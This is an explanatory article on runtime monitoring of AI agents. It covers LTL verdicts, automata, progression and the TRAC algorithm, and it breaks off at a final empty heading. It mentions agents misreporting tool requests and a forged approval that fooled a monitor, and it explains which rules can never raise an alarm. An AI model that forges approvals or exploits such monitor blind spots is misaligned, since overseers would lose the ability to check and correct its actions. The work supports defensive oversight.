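# Undecided verdicts when monitoring AI agents partway through a run

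## What a monitor sees partway through a run

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line, a database or an email account, and that works through a task in many steps. A monitor is a program that checks the agent's behaviour against rules as it works, for example that it must not delete data without approval. Partway through a task, the agent has often broken no rule so far, but an event that determines whether a rule is satisfied or violated may still be to come. The monitor then reports "undecided" instead of "satisfied" or "violated". Researchers in runtime verification, the study of checking programs while they run, worked out the theory of such verdicts for ordinary software years before language models could act as agents. Monitoring agents adds a difficulty, because much of their record is free text that has to be interpreted before any rule can be applied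 to it.

### The agent loop and its record

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A surrounding program sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model either requests a tool call, such as running a command, or writes a final message to the user, which ends the cycle. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs it, appends the request and the output to the prompt, and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Normally each new prompt is an exact copy of the previous one with new text added at the end.

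The model's own copy of that history is a poor record for a monitor, though. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation nears that limit, the agent software that the AI company Anthropic documents for developers replaces the older messages with a summary, which can lose specific instructions from early in the conversation. Also, when the main agent hands a subtask to a second agent, only the second agent's final response enters the main conversation. A monitor gets a more complete record by collecting events as they happen. Anthropic's software emits a message for each piece of text or tool request from the model and for each tool result. It also lets developers run their own code, called hooks, at fixed points in the cycle. A hook that runs just before a tool call takes effect can block the call.

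A monitor's designer chooses how much of a run to record. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) presents a monitor that checks only the order of tool calls and ignores wording, because a language model phrases the same thing differently from one run to the next. The paper tests it on a demonstration system with three agents, which handle weather, greetings and farewells. One rule required a transfer to the greeting agent to lead directly to the greeting tool and then straight back to the weather agent. Ten runs with a strong model in all three roles produced no violations. When a much smaller model filled the greeting and farewell roles, the agents sometimes called tools in the wrong order, and the monitor flagged the errors.

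In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) monitor agents that plan simulated medical evacuations and supply convoys. They record each event's time, actor, kind (tool call, tool result, observation or user message), tool, arguments and labels. They collect events between the agent's planning and the execution of its calls, so an agent cannot misreport what it asked for even if an attacker has diverted its planning. They also require that one tool call count as one moment, even when it makes several facts true at once. A monitor that advanced one step per fact would stretch every time window in its rules without anyone noticing.

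A labelling function turns the raw record of text and tool calls into the facts that the rules mention. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) defines this function for an agent whose internals nobody can inspect. The function takes the history of inputs and outputs so far and returns the set of facts that hold at the current step. A parser can identify a fact such as "the agent called the delete tool", but identifying "the agent greeted the customer warmly" requires a classifier, a language model or a person.

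A run is everything the agent does on one task. The trace is the sequence of events that the monitor reads from the run, and a prefix is the part of the trace so far. A rule classifies each complete run as compliant or violating. A verdict is what the monitor reports about a rule, given a prefix.

### Three rules for a data migration

Take an agent whose task is to move customer records out of an old database. Its trace has five events:

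1. **snapshot**: the agent saves a copy of the old database.
2. **open access**: the agent opens temporary access to it.
3. **approve**: a person approves the deletion of the old records.
4. **delete**: the agent deletes them.
5. **close access**: the agent closes the temporary access.

The company that runs the agent has three rules. The first forbids deletion before approval. The second requires the agent to eventually close any access it opens. The third requires it to do so within ten minutes.

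Rules about the order of events are hard to state exactly, so monitoring researchers mostly write them in linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL formulas combine simple statements, such as "this event is a deletion", with logical connectives (¬ for "not", → for "if … then") and operators that refer to later steps.

| Formula | Read as | Holds at a step when |
|---|---|---|
| G φ | always φ | φ holds at this step and every later one |
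| F φ | eventually φ | φ holds at this step or some later one |
| φ U ψ | φ until ψ | ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every step before that |
| φ W ψ | φ weak until ψ | φ U ψ holds, or ψ never comes and φ holds forever |

F, G and W can be defined in terms of U. F φ is short for "true U φ", G φ for ¬F¬φ, and φ W ψ for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ, where ∨ means "or". Some authors, including Alamdari and colleagues, write □ for G and ◇ for F.

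With "open" and "close" for the two access events, the company's rules become:

- **Rule 1:** ¬delete W approve
- **Rule 2:** G(open → F close)
- **Rule 3:** G(open → F≤10 min close)

Plain LTL can't express the subscript in rule 3, because it can express the order of events but not the time between them. In *Monitoring of real-time properties* (2006), Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart built monitors for a timed version of LTL, with the same three verdicts.

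Rule 1 needs the weak until because, with U, the rule would also require approval to come at some point, and an agent that never deleted anything would violate it if no one approved a deletion. Once a person has approved one deletion, the formula permits every later one, including those the approver never heard of. A company that wants a fresh approval for each deletion needs a different rule.

At step 2 the prefix is snapshot, open access, and all three rules are undecided.

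Neither of the events that matter for rule 1 has occurred yet. If the person approves next, the rule holds whatever the agent does afterwards, but if the agent deletes next, it has permanently broken the rule.

For rule 2, access is open and the agent still has to close it. It may do so at the next step, in an hour, or never. Even step 5 does not prove compliance, because the agent could open access again and leave it open.

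Rule 3 gives the agent ten minutes to close access after opening it. If the agent opened access at 14:02 and hasn't closed it by 14:12, it has violated the rule. Until then, it still has time to comply. The monitor needs its own clock, because if it ran only when the agent did something, it would never raise an alarm about an agent that hung with the access open.

All this assumes that the run continues. LTL describes infinite sequences, but an agent's run ends, and the usual remedy is to treat a finished run as one in which nothing further happens. A run that stops for good after step 2 therefore violates rule 2, because the closing never happens. At step 2, however, the monitor cannot determine whether the run will stop there. Even a finished run may not be final, because Anthropic's software lets a developer resume a session with its earlier context restored.

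### Which rules a prefix can settle

The form of the rule determines whether waiting will ever produce a verdict. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, call a prefix bad if no continuation can make the run compliant, and good if every continuation does. For rule 1, the prefix "snapshot, open access, delete" is bad and "snapshot, open access, approve" is good. A bad or good prefix stays that way when more events are added, so neither verdict ever needs revising.

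A **safety** rule is one for which every violating run has a bad prefix, meaning that the violation shows at some point in the trace. Rules 1 and 3 are both safety rules. A violation of Rule 1 shows at the unapproved deletion, and a violation of Rule 3 shows when the ten minutes run out.

A rule is **co-safety** if every compliant run has a good prefix, so that compliance can always be confirmed at some finite step. An example is "the agent eventually takes a snapshot", written F snapshot, which the migration run satisfies at step 1. Rule 1 has a good prefix but is not co-safety. If no one ever approves and the agent never deletes, the run complies with Rule 1, but no finite part of the trace proves it because a deletion could always come next.

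*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) discusses a rule from ordinary programming that closely resembles rule 1. A program must not start parallel threads before it has finished its initialisation, written ¬spawn U init. The monitor raises an alarm if a thread starts first, reports success if initialisation finishes first, and is undecided until either happens. Because the formula uses the strong until, the rule is co-safety but no longer safety. A program that never initialises and never starts a thread violates it, but no finite part of the trace can show the violation.

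Rule 2 is also a **liveness** rule. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines this as a rule that some continuation of the run can still satisfy, whatever has happened so far. One of the paper's examples is guaranteed service, the rule that every request eventually gets an answer, which has the same form as rule 2. However long the access has been open, the agent could still close it. A liveness rule therefore has no bad prefix, and a monitor that reads only the trace so far can never report a violation of it. Some liveness rules have good prefixes (F snapshot is both liveness and co-safety), but rule 2 has no good prefixes either.

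Alpern and Schneider also proved that every rule is a safety rule combined with a liveness rule. For example, the strong until formula ¬delete U approve requires that no deletion come before approval, which is the safety part, and that approval eventually come, which is the liveness part. The theorem helps when a policy mixes both parts in one sentence, because only the safety part can ever produce an alarm.

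Rule 3 replaces "eventually" in the liveness part with a deadline, so a trace can show that the rule was violated. However, someone must choose the deadline, and a migration that needs eleven minutes for good reasons will violate the rule. Some policies have no natural deadline. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of a rule that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice it receives. The company complies with this rule whether it pays at once or months later.

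### An open future and weak evidence

So far the monitor has had an exact record of what happened, and only the future was uncertain. In practice the past may be uncertain too. Suppose that at step 3 the person wrote, "Fine by me, once you've checked the copy," instead of pressing an approval button. The agent then deletes the old records. It has satisfied rule 1 if the message counts as an approval and violated it otherwise, and nothing it does later can change that. The monitor still has no verdict, because it cannot determine whether the prefix it has seen contains an approval.

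Kekatos and colleagues give these two conditions separate names. Trace-extension uncertainty means that a longer trace could overturn the verdict. Provenance uncertainty means that the verdict rests on a heuristic, such as a test for suspicious wording, when a firm verdict would need something like an explicit marking on the document. Only provenance uncertainty arises in their own system, because all their rules concern the past or the present state of the world. They note that a rule such as "the casualty must reach a surgical facility" would bring back trace-extension uncertainty, and that a verdict would then have to report the status of the rule separately from how far to trust the evidence.

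Waiting may settle a verdict that depends on what happens next, as it does for rule 1 once the person approves. When the evidence about what has already happened is weak, the monitor needs better evidence, which could come from asking the person what the message meant. Both problems can occur at once, as they do between the ambiguous message and the deletion, when the monitor cannot determine whether the person has approved or whether the agent will delete anything if they haven't.

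Much of the formal theory assumes that the second condition holds. Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor's definite verdicts are correct if the labelling function is perfect, meaning that it never assigns a false fact or misses a relevant one. This assumption matters because, under Rule 1, a single wrong label at step 3 changes "violated" to "satisfied". Wrong labels can also result from deliberate deception. In one of the experiments by Kekatos and colleagues, a forged authorisation discharged an obligation that bound the agent. The equivalent here would be an agent that could write an approval into the record under a person's name.

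### What happens to the agent in the meantime

The run continues while a verdict is undecided. By default, the software executes each tool call as soon as the model requests it, and some calls cannot be undone. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying and enforcing rules for agents and judged monitoring during the run to be the most mature means of enforcement. But they found that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a run, and the verdict on rule 2 can stay undecided for the whole run.

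Waiting for a definite verdict is a poor policy for the migration. Under rule 1, the deletion itself is the event that proves the violation, so a monitor that reads events after they take effect reports "violated" only once the records are gone. Under rule 2, no event can prove a violation. The people or software overseeing the agent therefore have to decide, while the verdict is still open, whether to let it continue, block its next action, make it wait, or have a person review the run. At step 2 they have little evidence for that decision, because an agent that will wait for approval and one that will delete the records at the next step have produced the same two events.

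## Three verdicts and how a monitor computes them

Bauer and colleagues introduced the three verdicts in 2006 as a way of reading LTL formulas on a trace that is still growing, and named this reading LTL3. The formulas are those of ordinary LTL, and only the verdict on a prefix is new. Let u be the prefix so far, φ the rule, and σ an infinite sequence of events that could follow u, so that uσ is a complete run. After u, the verdict on φ is

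- **satisfied** (⊤) if uσ satisfies φ for every σ,
- **violated** (⊥) if uσ satisfies φ for no σ,
- **undecided** (?) in all other cases.

A monitor that follows this definition reports "satisfied" on exactly the good prefixes and "violated" on exactly the bad ones. One continuation that complies with a rule and one that violates it are enough to show that the rule is undecided.

The definition covers every possible sequence of events, including those the agent would never produce, so a monitor can apply it without any information about the agent. But the verdict may stay undecided because of a violation that the agent cannot commit.

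### Why two verdicts are too few

Logicians had already defined ways to evaluate LTL on finite traces using only "true" and "false". Under a weak reading, a rule is true as long as nothing has gone wrong yet. Under a strong reading, it is true only once the trace itself has established it. For rule 1, which forbids deletion before approval, the readings compare as follows:

| Prefix | Weak reading | Strong reading | LTL3 |
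|---|---|---|---|
| snapshot, open access | true | false | undecided |
| snapshot, open access, approve | true | true | satisfied |
| snapshot, open access, delete | false | false | violated |

Under the weak reading, an agent that might delete the records at the next step gets the same "true" as an agent that already has permission. Someone who took that "true" as final could switch the monitor off just before the deletion. Under the strong reading, every run starts with "false" even though the agent has done nothing wrong, so the output doesn't change when the agent commits a violation.

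Some tools have used only two verdicts. *Monitoring Hierarchical Agent-based Simulation Traces* (Herd, Miles and colleagues, 2015) describes a debugging method by Dastani and Meyer for programs with several agents. The method reports "false" both when a program has violated a requirement and when the program has not yet fulfilled it. Herd and colleagues object that such a method does not detect violations as early as it could.

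Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, set out what a reading of LTL has to achieve if monitors are to use it. Two of their requirements concern the unknown future:

- **Impartiality**: if the verdict is "satisfied", every continuation satisfies the rule, and if it is "violated", every continuation violates it. A definite verdict can therefore never change later.
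- **Anticipation**: if every continuation satisfies the rule, the verdict is already "satisfied", and if every continuation violates it, the verdict is already "violated".

Neither impariality nor anticipation is enough alone. A monitor that always answered "undecided" would be impartial. A monitor that guessed "satisfied" or "violated" on every open prefix would meet anticipation, provided it was right about the good and bad prefixes. Together, the two requirements fully determine when a monitor answers "satisfied" or "violated", and the result is LTL3. A reading with only two verdicts can't be impartial, because it has to give one of them on an open prefix, and some continuation would overturn whichever it gives.

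An anticipatory monitor must sometimes report a violation before any single rule has been broken. Suppose the company adds a freeze rule, written G(freeze → G ¬close), which forbids the agent from touching the old database's access once the security team has frozen its settings. The agent opens access, and then the security team freezes the settings. Rule 2 now requires the agent to close the access and the freeze rule forbids it, so the run will violate one of them whatever happens next. A monitor for the two rules combined must report "violated" at the freeze, whereas separate monitors for each rule will both stay undecided.

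### Building the monitor as an automaton

The definition refers to infinitely many infinite sequences, and no program can try them all. Bauer and colleagues avoid this by using automata, which are sets of states with events that lead from one state to another. A Büchi automaton reads infinite sequences and accepts one if some path through its states, following the events in order, visits an accepting state infinitely often. The construction has five stages.

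1. *Two automata.* A standard translation turns the rule φ into a Büchi automaton that accepts the compliant runs, here called the compliance automaton. The same translation applied to ¬φ gives a violation automaton, which accepts the violating runs.
2. *Emptiness check.* For each state, an algorithm tests whether the automaton could accept any infinite sequence from there. This amounts to looking for a reachable loop through an accepting state, and it takes time proportional to the size of the automaton. The states that pass become the accepting states of a new automaton, which reads finite prefixes. The compliance automaton now accepts a prefix if some continuation would comply, and the violation automaton accepts it if some continuation would violate the rule.
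3. *Determinisation.* One event may allow several next states. The algorithm removes such choices by building an automaton whose states are sets of the old ones, so that it follows all the possible paths at once. If no transition fits an event, the automaton moves to the empty set and stays there.
4. *Product.* The monitor runs both automata side by side. If the compliance automaton rejects the prefix, the verdict is "violated", because no compliant continuation is left. If the violation automaton rejects it, the verdict is "satisfied". If both accept, the verdict is "undecided".
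5. *Minimisation.* The algorithm merges states that no future events could tell apart by their verdicts. The result is the smallest deterministic monitor for the rule.

The monitor needs the violation automaton because it is hard to test directly whether every continuation complies. It uses the automaton to search for one continuation that violates the property, and if none exists, every continuation complies.

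For rule 1, ¬delete W approve, the compliance automaton has the states *waiting* and *approved*. It starts in *waiting* and stays there while the agent neither gets approval nor deletes. An approval moves it to *approved*, where it stays whatever happens. It has no transition for a deletion in *waiting*. Both states are accepting, since a run with no approval and no deletion complies.

The violation automaton has its own *waiting* state and a *broken* state. An unapproved deletion moves it from *waiting* to *broken*, where it stays. It has no transition for an approval. At first, only *broken* is accepting, because a run violates the rule only if an unapproved deletion occurs.

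All four states pass the emptiness check. For the violation automaton's *waiting* state, this means that it now accepts prefixes in which no deletion has occurred but one still could. Neither automaton ever offers a choice between states, so determinisation only adds the empty set, called *dead* in the table below. Of all the possible pairs of states, the monitor can reach three:

| Compliance automaton | Violation automaton | Verdict | How the monitor gets there |
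|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | waiting | undecided | start of the run; stays on other events |
| approved | dead | satisfied | approval |
| dead | broken | violated | deletion without approval |

For the migration, the monitor reports "undecided" after the snapshot and again after the agent opens access, then "satisfied" after the approval. It can stop there because no later event leads out of that state.

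The initialisation rule from the same paper, ¬spawn U init, gives a monitor with the same shape, although it uses the strong until (U) rather than the weak until (W). The two kinds of rule differ only on runs in which neither event ever happens, and on those runs the monitor reports "undecided" forever. Changing W to U in rule 1 would therefore change what the company demands but not what the monitor reports.

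The construction can produce a very large monitor. Translating a formula of length n into Büchi automata can produce a number of states exponential in n, and determinisation can cause a second exponential increase. The worst case is of the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ states, or about four billion for n = 5. Minimisation doesn't remove the problem, because some rules need a monitor of doubly exponential size, as Kupferman and Vardi proved.

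Real rules have so far been much easier. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for formulas that other researchers had collected from practical specifications. The number of states was in the same range as the length of the formula, and almost all the monitors had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined. They attribute the small sizes to the formulas in the collection and note that the method does not guarantee them. Size also depends on the number of facts. If a monitor lists a transition for every possible event, each state needs 2ᵏ entries for k facts, or about a million for 20 facts.

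Most of this computation happens before the run starts. During the run, the monitor only looks up the next state after each event. Bauer and colleagues also avoid the second exponential increase in practice by skipping determinisation. Their program tracks the current set of possible states and computes the next set when an event arrives.

Rule 2 requires the agent to eventually close any access it opens. The rule has no good or bad prefixes, so every state in its monitor has the verdict "undecided", and minimisation merges them into one. The resulting monitor is correct but useless, because it no longer distinguishes an agent that has left access open from one that never opened it.

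### Rewriting the rule after each event

The other common method keeps that distinction. It stores the rule as a formula and, after each event, rewrites it into a new formula that describes what the rest of the run must fulfil. This rewriting is called progression, and the new formula is called the residual obligation. *Using temporal logics to express search control knowledge for planning* (Bacchus and Kabanza, 2000) uses progression in programs that search for plans.

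Progression relies on the fact that each operator splits into a part about the present and a part about the next step. With X φ for "φ holds at the next step", until splits like this:

φ U ψ ≡ ψ ∨ (φ ∧ X(φ U ψ))

In words, either ψ holds now, or φ holds now and the whole condition applies again from the next step. An event determines which facts hold now, so the monitor can replace each fact about the current step with "true" or "false" and keep the rest of the formula. *Decentralised LTL monitoring* (Bauer and Falcone, 2011) gives the full set of rules. P(φ) is the result of progressing φ through the latest event.

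| Formula | Result of progression |
|---|---|
| a fact p | true if p holds at this event, otherwise false |
| ¬φ | ¬P(φ) |
| φ ∨ ψ | P(φ) ∨ P(ψ) |
| X φ | φ |
| F φ | P(φ) ∨ F φ |
| G φ | P(φ) ∧ G φ |
| φ U ψ | P(ψ) ∨ (P(φ) ∧ (φ U ψ)) |

Conjunctions work like disjunctions, and weak until has the same rule as until, with W in place of U. Bauer and Falcone prove that a run satisfies φ if and only if the run without its first event satisfies P(φ). A monitor can therefore discard each event after rewriting the formula. If the formula becomes "true", the prefix is good, and if it becomes "false", the prefix is bad.

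For rule 1, the snapshot and the opening of access leave the formula ¬delete W approve unchanged. The approval then turns it into "true". A deletion at that point instead would have turned it into "false ∨ (false ∧ …)", which simplifies to "false".

Rule 2 takes a little more work. Write R for the whole rule, G(open → F close). Since "open → F close" means "¬open ∨ F close", the table gives

P(R) = (¬P(open) ∨ P(close) ∨ F close) ∧ R

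When the agent opens access, P(open) is true and P(close) is false, so the bracket reduces to F close. When an event does not open access, the bracket is true and only R remains. An F close left over from an earlier event is progressed separately: it stays as it is until the agent closes access, and then becomes "true" and drops out. The five events of the migration give:

| Step | Event | Residual obligation | Verdict |
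|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | snapshot | R | undecided |
| 2 | open access | F close ∧ R | undecided |
| 3 | approve | F close ∧ R | undecided |
| 4 | delete | F close ∧ R | undecided |
| 5 | close access | R | undecided |

The verdict is the same at every step, but the residual obligation changes. From step 2 to step 4, the agent still has to close the access. Before and after that, it has no access to close. If the agent opened access again at step 6, the obligation F close would return.

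The rule can miss a database left open. If the agent opened access to two databases and the labels recorded both simply as "open", closing one would discharge the obligation for both. To prevent this, the company would need separate facts for each database.

Residuals can grow as the run goes on. If the agent opened access three times in a row without closing it, plain rewriting would produce three copies of F close. A simplification step can delete the duplicates, and Bauer and Falcone report that in practice such steps usually keep the formula from growing.

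A residual is an ordinary formula, so one monitor can pass it to another. Bauer and Falcone developed their method for systems such as cars, where each component's monitor reads only that component's sensors and sending every reading to a central computer would overload the network. When a monitor's most urgent obligation depends on facts it cannot observe, it sends the residual to a monitor that can observe them. Similarly, when a developer resumes an old AI agent session, the agent's monitor could continue from the stored residual alone, without the earlier trace.

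### TRAC: progression for language-model agents

Alamdari and colleagues apply progression to agents in an algorithm called TRAC, short for Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance. At the start, the residual is the rule itself. At each step, the base version of the algorithm does the following:

1. It gives the agent its next input and records the output.
2. It runs the labelling function on the whole history so far to get the facts that hold now.
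3. It progresses the residual through those facts.
4. If the residual has changed, it adds the step number, input, output, facts and new residual to a list called the witness.
5. It reports "violated" if the residual is "false", "satisfied" if it is "true", and otherwise "not violated or satisfied yet", together with the witness.

The labelling function reads the whole history because a single message may show only part of a fact. The witness gives a reviewer the steps that changed the residual. For rule 2 in the migration, it would contain two entries, the opening and closing of access, since the other three events leave the residual unchanged.

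With perfect labels, their soundness theorem guarantees that TRAC is impartial: no extension of the history can overturn a definite verdict.

The theorem does not guarantee anticipation, and TRAC does not always achieve it. The freeze rule and rule 2, combined into one formula, give an example. After the agent opens access and the freeze comes, the residual contains both F close and G ¬close. No run can satisfy both, but the residual is not literally "false", so TRAC reports that the verdict is still open. It reports the violation only if the agent later closes the access. If the agent obeys the freeze, TRAC never reports the violation, although the violation has been certain since the freeze.

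A rule's wording can have the same effect. Bauer and colleagues discuss the formula G(p ∨ F false), which is equivalent to G p because "false" never comes true. If p fails at some step, the rule is violated for good. But progression leaves F false in the residual and rewrites it as F false at every later step. An extra simplification rule would handle this formula, but no short list of such rules covers all cases.

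In their 2011 paper, Bauer and Falcone state that any residual other than "true" or "false" means the prefix is undecided under LTL3. That is correct only if the monitor recognises every formula equivalent to "true" or "false". Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and cite a later version of the paper, in which Bauer and Falcone argue that unrecognised equivalents seldom occur in real specifications. This is plausible for a single rule written carefully by one person, but less so for rules that a company collects from its security, legal and operations departments, because rules that are harmless separately can conflict partway through a run. A monitor could catch these cases by testing after each event whether the residual can still be satisfied and whether it can still be violated. This test takes a lot of computation, and the automaton construction performs it in advance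 for every state.

The assumption about labels is the more serious limitation, because progression never changes a "true" or "false" verdict. If the labelling function wrongly labels a message as an approval, TRAC stops checking rule 1 for the rest of the run. If the function fails to label the closing of access at step 5, the residual of rule 2 keeps requiring it until the agent closes access again.

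Partly for this reason, Alamdari and colleagues also define a version of TRAC that restores the original rule after every definite verdict and keeps monitoring. This lets it count repeated violations, but it doesn't suit every rule. On rule 1, the approval at step 3 would produce "satisfied", and the algorithm would restore ¬delete W approve. The deletion at step 4 would then count as a violation, even though a person had approved it one step earlier. For a rule of this form, the monitor would have to restore the original only after violations.

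### What progression offers over automata

Alamdari and colleagues chose progression, although automata are more common in monitoring, partly because people can read the residual. "F close ∧ R" translates directly into "close the access you opened, and do the same for any access you open later", whereas the current state of an automaton is only a number. A developer can show that sentence to a reviewer or put it into the agent's next prompt. The difference is especially large for rule 2, because its minimised automaton has only one state and so can't show what the agent still has to do.

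Another reason is that developers can add and remove rules during a run. TRAC progresses each rule separately or joins them with "and". A new rule needs no new construction as long as the labelling function already supplies its facts. TRAC can also name the rule that the agent has violated. Part of this advantage comes from comparing TRAC with one large automaton for all the rules. A company that built a small automaton for each rule could also add one during a run and tell which rule the agent had violated.

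A rule added partway through a run does not account for earlier steps, whichever method the monitor uses. If the company introduced rule 2 at step 3 of the migration, the rule's residual would be plain R, which would not reflect that the agent had already opened access. To include the resulting obligation, the monitor would have to replay the stored trace through the new rule from the beginning.

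According to *Sampling-based Decentralized Monitoring for Networked Embedded Systems* (2013), progression, which rewrites the formula after each event, has a higher overhead during the run than stepping through a finished automaton, but it skips the translation and allows the formula to change at runtime. That overhead can matter on a small sensor with little computing power. For an AI agent it is probably negligible, because each step already requires a call to a large language model, and labelling the step may require another.

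## Leaning, waiting or never: what undecided can mean

Rule 2 requires the agent to close any access it opens. Its verdict is "undecided" both while the old database is open and when the agent has never opened it. Anyone overseeing the migration would want to tell those two cases apart. If no future event can settle a rule, there is no point in waiting for a verdict, and if a rule has a deadline, it helps to know how far off it is. Researchers have refined "undecided" to cover each of these cases. More than one refinement can apply to the same rule. No event can settle rule 2 during the run, but a monitor can still report at every step whether any access is open.

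### Which way an open verdict leans

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?* (2007), divided "undecided" into two verdicts. They called the resulting reading of LTL RV-LTL, for "runtime verification". It has four verdicts:

- **satisfied** (⊤) and **violated** (⊥), on the same prefixes as in LTL3
- **presumably satisfied** (⊤p), if LTL3 is undecided and the rule would hold if the run ended here
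- **presumably violated** (⊥p), if LTL3 is undecided and the rule would fail if the run ended here

RV-LTL uses FLTL, an older reading of LTL for finished traces, to determine whether a rule would hold if the run ended. Under FLTL, "eventually close" is true only if the agent closes access somewhere in the prefix, while "always" is true if its condition holds at every step. The weak and strong readings from the previous section are less discriminating. The weak one would count an unfulfilled "eventually close" as true, and the strong one would count "never delete" as false before the agent has deleted anything.

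For rule 2, the migration gives these verdicts:

| Step | Event | LTL3 | RV-LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | snapshot | undecided | presumably satisfied |
| 2 | open access | undecided | presumably violated |
| 3 | approve | undecided | presumably violated |
| 4 | delete | undecided | presumably violated |
| 5 | close access | undecided | presumably satisfied |

The verdict is "presumably violated" exactly while the residual obligation contains F close. Bauer and colleagues find the same pattern for a rule that every request must get an answer. The RV-LTL monitor for rule 2 therefore needs two states, whereas the smallest LTL3 monitor has only one.

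Bauer and colleagues build such a monitor by running an LTL3 monitor and an FLTL monitor side by side. The combined monitor reports the LTL3 verdict if it is definite and otherwise takes the lean from FLTL. A monitor that uses progression can get the lean from the residual if the rule doesn't use the "next" operator. The monitor counts every outstanding "eventually" or "until" as false and every outstanding "always" or "weak until" as true. At step 2 the residual is F close ∧ R, where R is the "always" formula for the whole rule. F close counts as false and R counts as true, so the conjunction is false and the verdict leans towards "violated".

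Researchers who monitor business processes, such as insurance claims handling, use the same division under other names. Maggi, De Giacomo, Montali and colleagues distinguish rules that are permanently satisfied, temporarily satisfied, temporarily violated and permanently violated. They define these states on finite traces because every claim ends, and the state at that point becomes the final verdict. Likewise, if an agent's run ends for good after step 2, a temporary violation of rule 2 becomes permanent. "Temporarily violated" is arguably the better name, because the verdict describes the rule's present state and is not a prediction.

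The lean can also separate rules that LTL3 treats alike. Rule 1 forbids deletion before approval, and its LTL3 monitor is the same whether the company writes it with the weak until (W) or the strong until (U). Under FLTL, as Bauer and colleagues define it, a strong until is true only if its second part comes true within the prefix. Before anyone approves, the two versions therefore lean in opposite directions:

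| Prefix | LTL3, both versions | ¬delete U approve | ¬delete W approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| snapshot, open access | undecided | presumably violated | presumably satisfied |
| snapshot, open access, approve | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| snapshot, open access, delete | violated | violated | violated |

Both leans are correct. A run that stopped after step 2 would violate the U version, which requires an approval, and comply with the W version, which doesn't. But the choice of version matters if software acts on the lean. A program that paused the agent at every "presumably violated" verdict would pause each migration at its first event under the U version. Under the W version, it would never pause the agent before an unapproved deletion, because the verdict goes straight from "presumably satisfied" to "violated".

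### Why a lean is not a probability

An undecided verdict in RV-LTL leans toward the result the run would have if nothing more happened, regardless of how likely that is. If an agent has closed its access in each of its last thousand migrations and opens access in the next one, the verdict on rule 2 is still "presumably violated". The verdict on rule 1 can be "presumably satisfied" for an agent that is one step away from deleting the records without approval. Estimating how likely each future is would require data about how agents behave. The lean also doesn't measure how good the evidence about past events is, although some monitors use the same four symbols for that purpose.

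The lean can even depend on the rule's wording. For example, the rule that the second event of a run must not be a deletion can be written in LTL as X ¬delete ("the next event is a non-deletion") or as ¬X delete ("it is not the case that the next event is a deletion"). The same complete runs satisfy both formulas, but after the first event, X ¬delete is presumably violated and ¬X delete is presumably satisfied.

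RV-LTL can give different verdicts to ¬X delete and X ¬delete, where X means "next". This follows from two requirements that Bauer and colleagues place on RV-LTL in addition to impartiality and anticipation. X φ must mean that a next step exists and satisfies φ, and negating a formula must reverse its verdict. If the trace has no next step yet, X delete and X ¬delete both fail, so ¬X delete holds. The probabilities of ¬X delete and X ¬delete could not differ, because the two formulas hold on exactly the same runs. RV-LTL also has a weak "next" operator, which is true when no next step exists, so people writing rules can express either meaning.

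Morgenstern, Gesell and Schneider object that RV-LTL can report "presumably true" after every finite prefix of a run that violates the rule. Suppose a rule requires that, from some step on, the database is always open or always closed. An agent violates this rule if it alternates between opening and closing the database forever. But after each event the database is either open or closed, and it would stay that way if the run ended there, so the verdict is "presumably true" at every step. Morgenstern and colleagues propose undecided verdicts that depend on the kind of rule, with separate ones for rules of the form "eventually always". An agent's run does end at some point, but the example still shows that a long series of "presumably true" verdicts is no evidence that a rule will hold in the long run.

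### When no verdict can come

Bauer and colleagues call a prefix ugly if no finite continuation turns it into a good or bad prefix. After an ugly prefix, an LTL3 monitor reports "undecided" however long it runs. Rule 2 has no good or bad prefixes, so even the empty prefix is ugly.

A rule is monitorable if it has no ugly prefix. Many authors call this strong monitorability. Weak monitorability requires only that at least one prefix leads to a definite verdict. Rule 1 is strongly monitorable, because at any undecided step the next event could be the approval or an unapproved deletion. Rule 2 is not even weakly monitorable.

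Joining rules 1 and 2 with "and" gives a rule that is weakly but not strongly monitorable. Until a person approves, a deletion would violate the joint rule. The approval permanently satisfies rule 1 and leaves only rule 2 to check, so the prefix "snapshot, open access, approve" is ugly. An LTL3 monitor reports "undecided" both before and after the approval, even though it can no longer raise an alarm once the approval is given.

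Bauer and colleagues show that all safety rules and all co-safety rules are strongly monitorable, and that some other rules are too. Their example can be adapted to an agent that writes a report. Until a person approves the report, the agent may only draft or wait, and if approval never comes, it must draft at every step:

((draft ∨ wait) U approve) ∨ G draft

An approval satisfies this rule, and any event before approval other than drafting or waiting, such as sending the report, violates it. If neither ever happens, the monitor reports "undecided" forever, even though an agent that keeps drafting complies and one that keeps waiting doesn't. With a safety rule, endless "undecided" verdicts would mean that the run complies, because every violation of such a rule shows up at some finite step. So the absence of an alarm is evidence of compliance only for some kinds of rule.

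Bauer and colleagues tested the size of their monitors on formulas from a collection of 447 practical specifications, which also let them count rules that are impossible to monitor. Dwyer and colleagues had gathered the specifications, mostly for concurrent and reactive software. Of the 108 formulas labelled as LTL, 97 were usable. For 43 of these, more than two-fifths, the monitor had only one state, with the verdict "undecided" (a later section of the same paper gives the number as 44). The collection includes the pattern "an event P must always be followed by an event Q", which is the form of rule 2. It shows that experienced engineers often write rules that are impossible to monitor, but not how common such rules are among companies that use AI agents.

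### Monitors that give up

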